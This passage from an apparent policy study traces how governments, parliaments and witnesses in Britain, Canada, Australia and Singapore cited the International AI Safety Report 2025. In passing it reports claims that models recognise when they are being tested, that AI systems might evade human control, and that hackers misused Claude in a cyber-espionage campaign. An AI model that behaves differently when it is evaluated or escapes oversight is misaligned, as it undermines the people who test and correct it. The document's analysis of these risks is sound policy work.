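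The Report offers less support for Kyle's choice of risk. His letter cited the Report on loss of control, an emerging risk, but ruled out work on bias, an established harm. There is a reasonable case for dividing the work this way, because an institute that works closely with defence scientists is better placed to study weapons than hiring software, but the Report doesn't make that case.

In the letter, Kyle relied on the Report for one substantive point, about risks from the models themselves, and gave no other source for it. He did not rely on it for the new name and remit, which he had already announced and which he justified mainly by the growth over 18 months in AI capabilities that matter for national security.

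### Ministers turn to the AI Security Institute

When members later asked about the same risks, ministers usually pointed to the AI Security Institute instead of citing the report, which suggests the February citation had not become regular practice in Kyle's department.

On 21 July, the science minister, Lord Vallance, told the House of Lords that safety was the reason the government had formed the Institute (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). He said it tests companies' models, looks for vulnerabilities and works with similar bodies abroad.

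Three days later Feryal Clark, a junior minister, answered a written question about what the government was doing to raise awareness of AI risks. In her answer, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Clark listed the National Security Strategy and the Chronic Risks Analysis, both published in June, and the Institute. She did not mention the Report, even though Britain had commissioned it to inform people about AI risks. Clark said the Chronic Risks Analysis covers misuse, disruption to society and the economy, and AI advancing faster than safety measures. The 2025 Report also covers all three subjects, but so does much other writing on AI, and Clark named no source for the analysis.

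In November, Baroness Lloyd told the Lords that the Institute existed to give the government "exactly this kind of evidence" about emerging risks. The Institute had tested more than 30 frontier models by then, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025).

In December, a member asked about AI systems that might evade human control, the risk for which Kyle had cited the Report in February. Kanishka Narayan, another junior minister, did not cite the Report in his answer of 17 December, which appears in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He replied that many experts took the possibility seriously and that it deserved close attention. He added that the Institute tracks capabilities that could help AI to escape control, and described the Alignment Project, which is to distribute up to £15 million for research on making AI systems reliably follow human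 values.

Ministers probably knew about the Report. The UK government had said in January that it would keep providing the Report's secretariat until it found a long-term international home, and the Institute that ministers repeatedly praised was part of that secretariat.

The form of the questions probably explains much of this. Members usually ask what steps a minister is taking, and an institute that tests models or a research fund is a better answer to that than a review of other people's research. The Institute's evidence was also newer. The 2025 Report covered evidence only up to December 2024, although by the end of 2025 ministers could also have used the two Key Updates. Some of the Report's findings may have reached ministers through the Institute's staff without being attributed to the Report, but parliamentary answers don't show whether this happened.

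Narayan also stressed uncertainty without citing a source. Asked on 3 December about superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), he said there was "considerable debate and uncertainty" but that the possibility must be taken seriously. His reply, in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), fits the 2025 Report's account of expert opinion quite well, but it would also fit almost any careful summary of the field.

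### MPs quote Bengio but not his report

MPs held a 90-minute debate on AI safety on 10 December in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber. No speaker names the International AI Safety Report in the text republished by the website Westminster Brief. Iqbal Mohamed, an independent MP, opened the debate. He thanked two members of PauseAI, a campaign group, for helping him prepare, and urged other MPs to read the briefing it had sent them.

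Mohamed did quote the report's chair, Bengio, who had said that if people build AIs that are smarter than us, compete with us and do not share our aims, "we're basically cooked". Mohamed then cited warnings from Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, two other leading computer scientists, and a one-sentence statement from May 2023. In the statement, hundreds of researchers and industry leaders said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

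These quotations suited Mohamed's argument better than the Report would have. He wanted an AI Bill and perhaps a new select committee, and Bengio's remark is short, alarming and easy to understand. If he had cited the Report on the same subject, he would have had to tell MPs that experts disagreed about whether loss of control was even plausible, which would have given them a more accurate picture of scientific opinion. Bengio's remark is conditional, and the disagreement is largely about whether the condition will ever be met.

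Mohamed used recent incidents to illustrate harms that had already happened. The most serious was a cyber-espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November, in which Chinese state-sponsored hackers used its Claude model against about 30 targets. AI did 80% to 90% of the work of breaking in. The 2025 Report predated the campaign, and its general finding that AI could assist hackers would have sounded less alarming.

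Ben Lake, a Welsh MP, said that Hinton and Bengio had called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that developers could do it safely. He asked the government to bring the United States and China together for another safety summit. Lake accurately described Bengio's position as a campaigner, but his remarks provide no information about the Report.

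Several speakers were more interested in AI's benefits or doubted that the technology should be regulated at all. Mark Sewards, who had launched a chatbot version of himself for constituents, found that strict limits on what it could say made it safer but much less useful. He asked for businesses to have room to experiment. Martin Wrigley argued that most of the harms under discussion were old ones that AI made quicker and easier, and he wanted Parliament to regulate uses and outcomes. He also pointed out that AI gives unpredictable answers, so the usual way of testing software, with known inputs and expected outputs, does not work. The 2025 Report had found much the same weakness in developers' spot checks, and Wrigley could have cited that finding without accepting anything Mohamed said about extinction.

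Shockat Adam also raised the Institute's new name. He complained that the government had narrowed the Institute's remit to crime, biological attacks and national security, and so risked overlooking "harms that can be built directly into the systems". He was right about bias, but wrong if he meant every danger that arises inside a model. Kyle had told Onwurah in a February letter, citing the Report, that such dangers were part of the reason for the Institute's work. Narayan, who replied for the government, did not quote that letter. He praised the Institute's testing and said the government would regulate most AI where people use it, but would not say when a bill might appear.

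Onwurah, the committee chair, who had received both of Kyle's letters, also spoke in the debate. She said that Kyle's successor had promised her committee to legislate wherever a need arose, but had not committed to an AI Bill. Neither her case for scrutiny nor the minister's reply mentioned the Report.

### Canada's hearings

Canada had close ties to the Report through Bengio and his institute, Mila. But witnesses in Ottawa also opened their evidence without it.

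On 26 November, Malo Bourgon appeared before the House of Commons Standing Committee on Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics. Bourgon runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that has warned about superintelligence for many years. In his opening statement, recorded in the committee's *Evidence* (2025), he said that racing towards superintelligence with current techniques would by default end in loss of control and probably human extinction. He mainly cited Hinton, Bengio and the one-sentence statement of 2023. He asked Canada to say publicly that the race was too dangerous, and suggested that the House call company leaders to testify under oath.

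Part of Bourgon's evidence resembles the First Key Update, published six weeks earlier. He told the committee that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and that this "threatens the validity of all safety evaluations". The update made a weaker claim, based on a few laboratory studies. Bourgon was closer to the 2025 Report when he said that such behaviour was not catastrophic at current levels of capability. His prediction of extinction goes far beyond anything the report's experts agreed on.

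The other witness that day, the lawyer Antoine Guilmain, argued that newer, faster and heavier laws are not necessarily better. Canadian law on privacy, copyright and liability already applied to AI, he said, and Parliament should look for gaps before adding to it. He criticised the country's abandoned AI bill for containing at least 70 references to future regulations in 20 pages, and noted that the EU had just proposed delaying parts of its AI Act.

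Guilmain warned about burdensome laws that do little good, and Bourgon about waiting until it is too late. Together these warnings describe the evidence dilemma, though neither witness used the term in his opening statement. It might have helped the members, who had to reconcile the two warnings. Michael Barrett, a Conservative, asked Bourgon whether voluntary codes were enough or whether the most dangerous development should stop. Bourgon replied that ordinary uses of AI needed ordinary regulation, but that one country slowing down alone would achieve little at the frontier. Abdelhaq Sari, a Liberal, wondered whether the state could regulate the development of a technology at all, or only its use.

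Luc Thériault, the Bloc Québécois member who had proposed the study, told the witnesses he was alarmed by a "Statement on Superintelligence" signed by Hinton, Bengio and many others, which he said "blew me away". He then paraphrased words about pandemics and nuclear war that come from the 2023 statement, so he may have conflated the two. Both are short public appeals, and a long scientific review is unlikely to provoke the same reaction.

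Five days later the committee heard from Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour, who run Conjecture, an AI safety company. Both have ties to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence. Alfour, who helped found it, said it had approached lawmakers in Canada, the United States, Britain and the EU. The following week, an MP noticed ControlAI members in the public gallery at Westminster Hall.

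In the committee's *Evidence* (2025) for 1 December, both men based their opening arguments on the 2023 statement. Leahy asked Canada to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, start negotiating an international ban and prevent its development on Canadian soil. He also said that leading scientists now thought superintelligence could arrive by 2030 or sooner. Some leading scientists do think this, but the 2025 Report's experts had not agreed on the pace of progress.

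Linda Lapointe, a Liberal, said she found the testimony very disturbing. She asked how important it was for countries to have public institutes that test advanced AI, as Canada does. Alfour agreed that measuring AI was important, but thought "we may already be way past that". In his view, the experts had given their warning and governments should now act on it. This helps to explain why campaigners made so little use of the Report. Someone who holds this view sees no need for another careful review of the evidence, and one that records wide disagreement could even be a hindrance.

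Witnesses before the Standing Senate Committee on Transport and Communications had quite different concerns. The committee's *Evidence* (2025) covers a hearing on 25 November, the day the Second Key Update came out. Jordan Zed, a senior official, said Canada lagged in adopting AI and turning research into products. His colleague Samir Chhabra spoke about copyright and deepfakes, and named the Canadian AI Safety Institute and a voluntary code with 46 signatories as part of the government's response. Olivier Blais, an AI entrepreneur, wanted clearer rules on who owns work made with AI. The 2025 Report covers both deepfakes and copyright, but officials had received more than 1,000 submissions on AI and copyright, so they had little need of the Report to know that people were worried.

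### MI5's warning and the Lords Library

In late 2025 a sentence by the head of MI5, Britain's domestic security service, gained more attention in Parliament than the Report did. In an annual speech on threats to the country, he mentioned possible future risks from "non-human, autonomous AI systems which may evade human oversight and control". The written question that Narayan answered on 17 December used those words without attribution. Lord Fairfax, a Conservative peer, quoted them in his question for a Lords debate on 8 January 2026 (Hansard, 2026). Fairfax opened the debate by calling superintelligence "the most pressing issue facing humanity".

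The MI5 chief had been more cautious. He said he was not forecasting Hollywood scenarios and that AI might never "mean" harm, but that it would be reckless to ignore its potential to cause harm. His warning was hard to dismiss as campaigning because he was a security chief and called himself a tech optimist.

A House of Lords Library briefing, apparently written for Fairfax's debate, used the 2025 Report to explain how an AI system might escape control. The Report describes an active route, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and a passive one, in which people hand over decisions to systems that are too fast or complicated for anyone to oversee properly. A bank or ministry could lose control passively by handing over decisions one at a time for convenience, even if its AI systems were not hostile.

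The Library made one small mistake, crediting the Report's commission to the 30 countries at the Bletchley summit instead of to Britain.

The Library's briefing was the most natural use of the Report in either parliament. The Library serves peers of every party and has to avoid taking sides, so it needs sources that explain a risk without recommending a law. If the briefing gave a peer a clearer idea of how loss of control could happen, that was conceptual use of research, even if the peer never mentioned the Report in the chamber. Fairfax relied on MI5 for the question that set the terms of the debate.

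### Why testimony counts for less than a committee's findings

Legislatures publish what witnesses say whether or not anyone believes it. Bourgon and Guilmain gave the same committee nearly opposite advice, and both are in its official record. If either had cited the Report, we would know that he had heard of it and thought it would help his case, but not what the committee thought of it. A citation by Bengio would be even weaker evidence, since he could hardly avoid mentioning his own report.

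Transcripts can also contain mistakes. The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard from the academics Ethan Mollick and Roman Yampolskiy in its inquiry into AI. The published transcript includes a notice that neither the witnesses nor the members have had the chance to correct it.

Written submissions from campaign groups are easier to check because the groups have time to quote accurately and add references. However, these groups are promoting a cause, and a committee may receive hundreds of submissions. An invitation to give evidence in person is one sign that members found a submission useful. Privacy International received an invitation after writing to the human rights committee.

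Members' questions are better evidence than witnesses' remarks of what legislators noticed, and ministers' replies are better evidence of what a department is prepared to defend in public. Kyle's February letter therefore counts for more than a witness's remark would have. He signed it as a minister, it set out government policy, and he promised to place it in the libraries of both Houses. However, he was explaining a decision he had already announced.

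A committee's findings are stronger evidence because members have to choose between the claims they have heard. If they based a recommendation on the Report's account of loss of control, they would have chosen it over rival accounts and would have to defend it when the government replied.

Neither of the two British citations whose later effects can be traced has led to a finding of that kind. By December, Kyle's department no longer included his passage on risks from the models themselves in its answer on the subject. The Library's briefing informed a debate that was not set up to produce recommendations.

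The human rights committee eventually concluded that Britain needed an AI Bill to protect human rights. According to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*, the government had made no commitments by the deadline for its response.

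## Government documents in Australia, Canada and Singapore

Australia, Canada and Singapore all took part in the international AI safety work surrounding the report, and all three wanted AI to help their economies grow. Their documents can therefore help test whether governments leave the report out when growth is their priority. If that were the only reason for leaving it out, their growth plans would not mention the report, but their safety documents would.

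### Australia's web pages and panel members

Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has separate web pages for the 2025 Report, each update and the second full edition. The pages summarise each document and name Australians who took part.

Bronwyn Fox represented Australia on the advisory panel for the 2025 Report by Bengio and colleagues. Liming Zhu held the seat by October, according to the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). Zhu was a research director at Data61, the digital research arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Other contributors included the Gradient Institute, a research organisation.

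The department last revised these pages on 1 June 2026, so their wording may have been different in 2025. Their publication dates are also unreliable, because the department dated its page for the *International AI Safety Report 2026* to February 2025, a year before that edition came out.

Officials highlighted two findings on the page for the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025). The first was that safeguards against misuse had improved but remained fragile, and the second was that companies' safety frameworks were hard for outsiders to verify. Officials also wrote that 12 companies had published frameworks "in 2025", but 12 was the running total and some of the frameworks were older.

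Posting a report makes it easier to find but doesn't commit a government to anything in it. To rely on the report, a government has to connect one of its findings to something it is doing. Australia had a good opportunity to do this with the second finding, that outsiders can't easily check what companies promise. That finding gives a government a reason to employ people who can test the models, and Australia announced an institute to do so on the day the update came out.

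### The Australian AI Safety Institute

Australia's industry minister, Tim Ayres, and his assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, said on 25 November that the new Australian AI Safety Institute would evaluate emerging AI capabilities, share information and advise on where laws might need updating (Ayres and Charlton, 2025, *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*). They did not mention the International AI Safety Report or any other research.

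An internal briefing from the day before suggests that officials had Australia's earlier political promises in mind instead. The briefing appears in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026), a set of papers released under freedom-of-information law. Officials told ministers that the announcement would "reaffirm Australia's commitment" to international work on AI safety as a signatory to the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul Declaration and the Paris Statement. A government can keep such promises by founding an institute, but Australia had made no comparable promise to act on a scientific review.

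The department blacked out much of the briefing, so officials may have discussed the report in the redacted parts. In a second briefing, for February 2026, officials wrote "Nil" under "data referenced". By then the institute had A$29.8 million over four years and a plan for four teams. It would monitor and test AI and advise regulators, but would have no enforcement powers.

The government also gave the institute its own two categories of danger. *Upstream risks* lie in a model's capabilities and in how developers build and train it, while *downstream harms* are the effects on people once someone uses it. A model's ability to explain how to make a pathogen is an upstream risk, and an attack that uses that ability is a downstream harm. The 2025 Report would discuss both under malicious use. Australia's categories suit a government that wants one institute to study models and each regulator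 to deal with harm in its own sector.

### Guidance for Australian businesses

The National AI Centre, the Australian government's main body for helping businesses use AI, published *Guidance for AI Adoption* on 21 October 2025, six days after the First Key Update. The guidance condenses the ten "guardrails" of a voluntary 2024 standard into six practices, such as deciding who is accountable for an AI system and keeping people in control of it.

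The National AI Centre named an ISO standard for managing AI and a risk framework from the US standards agency, NIST, as its main international sources. It also invoked the Bletchley Declaration. It did not include the International AI Safety Report among these sources or cite it in its table of definitions. The centre adapted its definition of general-purpose AI from another ISO standard and took "systemic risk" from the EU's AI Act. For "risk analysis" it cited the EU's Code of Practice, which Bengio, the report's chair, had helped to write.

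Ignorance of the report is an unlikely reason, because the National AI Centre credits the Gradient Institute and Data61 with major parts in developing the guidance, and both had links to the report. A more likely reason is that the guidance was for businesses, which needed procedures to follow. A company can organise its work around an ISO standard and ask an auditor to check the result, which it can't do with a review of evidence.

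Some of the guidance resembles the 2025 Report. The centre warned that even developers don't fully understand general-purpose AI, and that nobody can test every possible use before release. But these views are too common among AI researchers to suggest a particular source.

### One mention in the National AI Plan

The Australian Government released its National AI Plan on 2 December. The plan's three goals are to capture the opportunities of AI, spread the benefits and keep Australians safe. Much of the first part concerns investment, including company plans for data centres that could exceed A$100 billion.

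The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *National AI Plan* (2025) cites the report by name once, near the end, in a passage on Australia's part in international AI safety. The plan says that involvement in the report "lets us offer evidence and insights" to global efforts against AI-related harm. It describes what Australia contributed to the report but does not mention what the government learned from it.

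Officials attributed the report to "UK Government 2025" in the plan but left it out of the reference list. The list also omits many of the Australian government documents cited in the plan, so they probably did not mean this as a slight. Most of the entries are sources for figures, such as Australia's rank in data-centre investment. The report did not belong among them because officials had cited it as an example of diplomacy, not as evidence.

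The safety chapter warned that AI would probably worsen existing threats to national security and create unknown ones, and it listed artificial general intelligence among emerging threats. It gave no source for either statement, though it could have cited the International AI Safety Report as evidence.

The plan's main decision on regulation was to rely on existing laws and regulators, and to add new rules if those proved inadequate. For a major AI incident, the plan refers to the government's general crisis management framework. Relying on existing laws is one response to the evidence dilemma, since the government would wait for clearer evidence while funding an institute to look for it. The plan doesn't mention the dilemma, and nothing in it suggests that the 2025 Report affected the decision.

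### Canada's institute and strategy consultation

Canada announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2024, according to the OECD's entry on the *Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI Canada)* (2026). That was two months before the 2025 Report was published, so the Report can't have been a reason for founding the institute.

The 2026 version of the institute's official page, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute*, does not mention the report either, although a Canadian chairs the report. The ministry says the institute will study fraud and impersonation with AI-generated content, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight". The page lists three international documents: the mission statement of the network of AI safety institutes, a research agenda on AI-generated content and an agreement with Australia. The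 Logic's *Major report warns that rapid AI advances are upping the tech's risks* covered both the institute's research plans and the 2025 report, but this does not show that the report influenced those plans.

In October 2025, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada asked the public how to renew Canada's AI strategy. Its questions covered adoption, investment and computing infrastructure as well as trust and safety. The ministry's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026) summarises submissions from more than 11,300 respondents and 32 reports from members of an expert task force. The summary came out on 2 February 2026 (Baker McKenzie, *Canada insights from national AI strategy consultation*, 2026), too early to use the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which was published the next day.

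The ministry's summary of the public's answers does not name the 2025 Report, but this omission shows little. Staff used AI models from four companies to sort about 64,600 answers into themes, and people then checked the results. A respondent could have quoted the report at length, and the summary might include only a line about demand for independent audits. BetaKit's *Ottawa releases findings from AI task force and public consultation* complained that readers can't tell who held a given view or how many people did. The summary also records advice to the government and makes no decisions that the ministry could have cited the report to support.

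### How the Singapore Consensus used the 2025 Report

Of the three countries, Singapore most clearly relied on the substance of the International AI Safety Report. On 26 April 2025 it hosted a conference of more than 100 researchers, officials and company staff from 11 countries to agree on what AI safety research should tackle next. The Singapore AI Safety Institute announced the outcome on 8 May in *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025).

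*The Singapore Consensus* (2025) says it "builds on" the International AI Safety Report. It follows the 2025 Report's definition of general-purpose AI to set its own scope, and credits the Report with inspiring its structure of three research areas, each linked to a part of the Report.

| Part of the 2025 Report | Research area in the Consensus | Examples of proposed research |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 3.3 | Assessing risk | Better tests for dangerous abilities; secure access for outside auditors |
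| Chapter 3.4.1 | Developing trustworthy systems | Safeguards that survive tampering; ways to see why a model gave an answer |
| Chapter 3.4.2 | Control after release | Monitoring of misuse; off-switches; tracking where models and data came from |

The 2025 Report described the limits of existing techniques, and the Consensus turns such limits into research tasks. For example, the Report found that spot checks often miss hazards, and the Consensus calls for a science of measurement that would separate three problems. A model may pass a test through a trick unrelated to the ability being tested, it may have the ability but behave differently in real use, or the test may not capture what its designers mean by a word such as "deception". Each problem needs a different remedy, so separating them is more useful to a researcher than a general warning that tests are unreliable.

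The coordinators used the evidence dilemma similarly. They summarised both sides of it fairly and argued for resolving it by studying risks before they cause harm, with methods that other industries already use. In the Delphi method, experts make separate estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and then revise their own. In event-tree analysis, engineers start from one failure and trace what could follow, as they do for nuclear reactors. The coordinators cited the 2025 Report, which had already listed such techniques. California's experts had started from the same dilemma but arrived at a very different proposal, disclosure rules.

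Tegmark and his colleagues also quoted more of the 2025 Report's discussion of loss of control than most of the politicians who used the Report. They included the full range of expert opinion and treated the disagreement as a reason for more research, which was more faithful to the Report than the RAISE Act sponsors' press releases were. However, they followed the passage with the 2023 statement on extinction, so the view of the more worried experts comes last.

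They were less careful about the Report's official standing, describing it as "backed by 33 governments". The 33 include the UN, the EU and the OECD, which are not governments, and a seat on the advisory panel does not amount to an endorsement.

Besides the 2025 Report, the Consensus drew on about a dozen research agendas, including some from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. One of its prominent ideas, that rivals should share certain safety findings because an accident would hurt them all, comes from work other than the Report. The coordinators compared this to the way Boeing and Airbus cooperate on aviation safety. Without the Report, the Consensus would probably have covered many of the same topics, but with a different framework.

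As in California and Brussels, some people worked on both the Consensus and the Report. Bengio and Dawn Song sat on the committee that planned the Consensus, and Mindermann listed the International AI Safety Report as one of his affiliations. These contributors were partly continuing their own work, so the citations are weak evidence that the Report had persuaded anyone new. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) again names the Report as a source, but in a sentence almost identical to the 2025 one.

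### A research agenda is not national policy

The Singaporean government was closely involved in the Consensus. Wilfred and Lee work for its information and media regulator. In *Strengthening global AI Safety*, the hosts called the result "a significant international milestone".

The Singapore Conference on AI's *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is a "living document" meant to encourage discussion and international research. It bases its choice of research topics on the 2025 Report, but funders and laboratories are free to ignore those topics, and it places no duties on companies or on Singapore's own agencies. The contributors took part as individuals, and the coordinators explicitly excluded research on AI policy.

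### Does a growth agenda explain the silence?

| Document | Date | Main purpose | Use of the report | Decision that rests on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore Consensus | 8 May 2025 | Safety research | Definition, structure and arguments | Choice of research priorities |
| Australia: guidance for businesses | 21 October 2025 | Responsible adoption | Not among the main sources or definitions | None |
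| Australia: announcement of safety institute | 25 November 2025 | Safety | None | None |
| Australia: National AI Plan | 2 December 2025 | Growth, with a chapter on safety | One mention, as diplomacy | None |
| Canada: consultation summary | 2 February 2026 | Advice on a growth-led strategy | None in the account of public answers | None |
| Canada: safety institute's page | 2026 version | Safety | None | None |

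A growth agenda alone does not explain this pattern. Australia named the report in its growth plan but not when it announced a safety institute, and Canada's safety institute doesn't mention it either. The Singapore Consensus also opens with the economic argument that trustworthy AI lets people adopt the technology with confidence and leaves "maximal space for innovation".

The type of document is a better guide to how the report was used. Summarising science for the Singapore Consensus required a scientific review. Australian ministers were keeping diplomatic promises, and the National AI Centre was telling businesses which standards to follow. Even the same person's use of the report could vary with the type of document. Malo Bourgon did not mention the report in his opening statement to Canadian MPs, where he was campaigning, but he had earlier contributed to the Singapore Consensus, which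 cites it throughout.

Concern about economic growth may still have affected how Australia used the report. The government had earlier proposed mandatory guardrails for AI, but its Productivity Commission advised against new regulation except as a last resort. IAPP's *Australia unveils AI policy roadmap* describes the plan as part of a wider international retreat from rules that might discourage investment. A government moving in that direction had little reason to emphasize findings about weak safeguards, and could more comfortably cite the report to show that it was a good international citizen.

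Comparing Australia's national plan with Singapore's research agenda is also not quite fair to Australia, because they are different kinds of document. Singapore's national AI strategy is the closer equivalent, and it dates from December 2023, before any edition of the report was published.

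## The United Kingdom's AI Opportunities Action Plan

The UK government published the AI Opportunities Action Plan and its response to it on 13 January 2025, 16 days before the final 2025 Report came out, so neither document could have cited that Report. They also did not cite the Interim Report, which had been public for eight months.

This omission is more surprising in Britain than it would be elsewhere because the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which published the plan, also contained the AI Safety Institute, which hosted the report's secretariat. Some DSIT staff were helping Bengio finish the report while others were preparing to expand the use of AI across the economy.

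Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, had commissioned the plan in July 2024, according to UK Parliament's *Publication of the AI Opportunities Action Plan and the Government Response* (2025). He gave the job to Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a public research funder. Clifford made 50 recommendations in DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2025), including at least 20 times as much public computing power for AI research by 2030, special zones where data centres would get power and planning approval faster, and a new unit to back British companies at the frontier of AI.

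### What Clifford wrote about safety

Clifford dealt with AI safety mainly in recommendation 23. He asked the government to keep supporting the AI Safety Institute and to expand its work on testing models, basic safety research and society's resilience to AI. He also wanted ministers to explain quickly how they would regulate frontier models. He wrote that a top priority for any such rules should be to preserve the "capability, trust and collaboration" that the institute had built up.

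The institute had been able to test frontier models before their release only because companies let it. A law that antagonised those companies might have led them to withdraw access, although a law could also have made access compulsory.

Clifford thought the government must protect people from AI's "most significant risks", but he did not say what they were. The Interim Report had sections on cyberattacks, dangerous uses of science and loss of control, so citing it would have shown readers which risks he might have meant.

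He argued that heavy spending was an "asymmetric bet" given the uncertainty about AI progress. If progress slows, Britain will still benefit from today's models and from better infrastructure and skills. If it continues, a country with no stake in advanced AI may have no say in how the technology develops. He therefore judged that investing too little was much riskier than investing too much.

The evidence dilemma in the 2025 Report is similar, since a government has to act before it knows how fast AI will advance. But Clifford applied this reasoning to investment, while the Report applies it to protection. Rapid progress would make a British stake in AI more valuable but leave less time to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, and Clifford's bet accounts only for the first effect.

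He did argue that successful British companies would give the country influence over "future AI's values, safety and governance", so he saw growth partly as a route to safety. The argument has some merit, because countries without leading AI companies have little leverage over the people who build the models. But a government that owns part of a company also has a financial reason not to delay that company's products.

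### The evidence behind the plan

Clifford used 21 footnotes, mostly to support figures on skills, regulation and AI adoption. Some of the evidence was thin. His claim that AI assistants could free up to 20% of an employee's time came from interviews with business leaders. His largest figure, that adopting AI could add £400 billion to the British economy by 2030, came from a report by the consultancy Public First on Google's impact in the UK. That is a weak basis for a national forecast, since Google would be one of the main beneficiaries of AI adoption.

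The Action Plan gave no source for its most important claim about the technology, that "experts, on balance, expect rapid progress to continue", and described it as the author's own judgement. The Interim Report was the obvious source of expert opinion on this, but it would have complicated the claim, because its contributors disagreed about whether progress would be slow, rapid or extremely rapid.

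In the plan, Clifford assumed that AI's need for computing power would keep growing fourfold each year, about the rate that the 2025 Report gives for training. The estimate was common among AI researchers by 2024, so the similarity is weak evidence that he took it from the Report. Elsewhere in the plan, he wrote that the computing power used to train frontier models had grown 10,000-fold in the five years to 2024 and would probably keep growing at a similar rate. That is more than sixfold a year, which is quite different from the fourfold estimate, and the plan gives no source for either rate.

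Most of the web pages in the footnotes are listed as accessed on 15 October 2024, which suggests that Clifford had done much of his research by then. The Interim Report had been out for five months, and he cited several other documents from 2024.

### The promise of a frontier AI law

The government's formal reply, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan: government response* (2025), was more specific than Clifford about regulation. DSIT promised to consult on a law to protect people from the "critical risks" of the next generation of the most powerful models. It also intended to make the AI Safety Institute a statutory body. DSIT gave spring 2025 as the timetable for these plans.

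The law firm BCLP complained that the response did not clarify what kind of regulation the government had in mind. That was a fair criticism of the main text, where DSIT said only that it would set out its approach. DSIT made a firmer commitment in a table of replies to each recommendation, but even there it did not say what the law would require. In *Unpacking the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan*, the law firm Hogan Lovells expected a limited bill aimed at advanced models.

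The Interim Report covers the kinds of danger that such a law might address, but DSIT did not cite it and had little need to. Labour's 2024 election manifesto had already promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, so the commitment did not come from the 2025 Report.

Spring passed without a bill, and in December 2025 a minister still would not tell MPs when one might appear.

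### One department with two jobs

Kyle was responsible for both the AI Safety Institute and a new AI Opportunities Unit, which tracked progress on Clifford's plan and gave Kyle regular reports. A third group, the Sovereign AI Unit, was to find and support British AI companies and make agreements with foreign ones.

DSIT did promote the 2025 Report. By 18 February 2025, the report's official page offered the executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish. The government later withdrew the page because the report had moved to its own website.

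Combining the two jobs made it easy for officials planning for growth to ask colleagues about risk. It also created a conflict of interest, because DSIT was partnering with Anthropic while its own scientists were supposed to scrutinise the company's models. On 14 February 2025, the department announced a new focus on security for its safety institute and an agreement between the Sovereign AI Unit and Anthropic on using AI in public services and science. Anthropic's chief executive said the company would also keep working with the institute on evaluating AI.

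This does not show that anyone softened a test result. But the 2025 Report had warned that competition gives governments, as well as companies, a reason to give risk management lower priority. In his foreword to the January response, Prime Minister Keir Starmer wrote that "this race is speeding up and we must continue to move fast".

### Renaming the AI Safety Institute

The February announcement was the department's first major statement on AI risk after the 2025 Report came out. Kyle told the Munich Security Conference that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he credited the Report and its chair with warning that danger might come from AI models themselves. Ten days later, he repeated the passage almost word for word in his letter to Chi Onwurah, the committee chair.

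Kyle made a stronger statement in the speech than in the letter, saying that losing control of advanced AI "would be catastrophic" and "must be avoided at all costs", although he had begun the speech by rejecting "the doomsayers and the pessimists". His statement does not contradict the Report, whose experts disagreed mainly about whether such a loss of control could happen, but he did not mention that disagreement.

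Most of the scientific evidence in the speech came from the institute's own research:

- In 2024, AI models performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions for the first time.
- Every model that the institute tested was vulnerable to attacks designed to get around its safeguards.
- AI's capabilities would almost certainly keep improving, and new risks would come from systems that complete tasks with little human instruction.

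The institute's last finding already covered much of what Kyle wanted from the Report, so citing it in Munich mainly gave international backing to a concern that British scientists had raised themselves. The results on safeguards also resemble the Report's finding that no training method reliably prevented unsafe outputs, but Kyle attributed them to the institute's tests.

The accompanying press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, does not name the Report. It quotes Kyle saying that the institute's work "won't change". Kyle (2025), in *Written Statements*, later told the Commons that the new name reflected priorities the team had "always focused on". His main reason for caring about risk was economic. He argued in Munich that businesses would use AI only if they trusted it, so security and innovation went together. He also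 assured companies that the institute's tests were not a barrier to selling their products.

Critics such as the MP Shockat Adam objected that the institute would not study bias. Kyle had left bias to other parts of his department, which were addressing it through a research competition, the Fairness Innovation Challenge, and other work. But the competition is much smaller than a national institute with privileged access to frontier models.

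The institute's research probably changed less than its name. In January 2025, before the renaming, Clifford described its work as model evaluations, foundational safety and societal resilience. A year later, the government listed what its new money would pay for under nearly the same three headings. The clearest addition in February 2025 was a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse.

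### The industrial strategy and the compute roadmap

On 23 June 2025, the government launched DSIT's *Digital and Technologies Sector Plan* as part of its ten-year industrial strategy. The plan covers AI and five other technologies. It does not mention the AI Security Institute or the 2025 Report, although drafters in DSIT had had months to read the Report.

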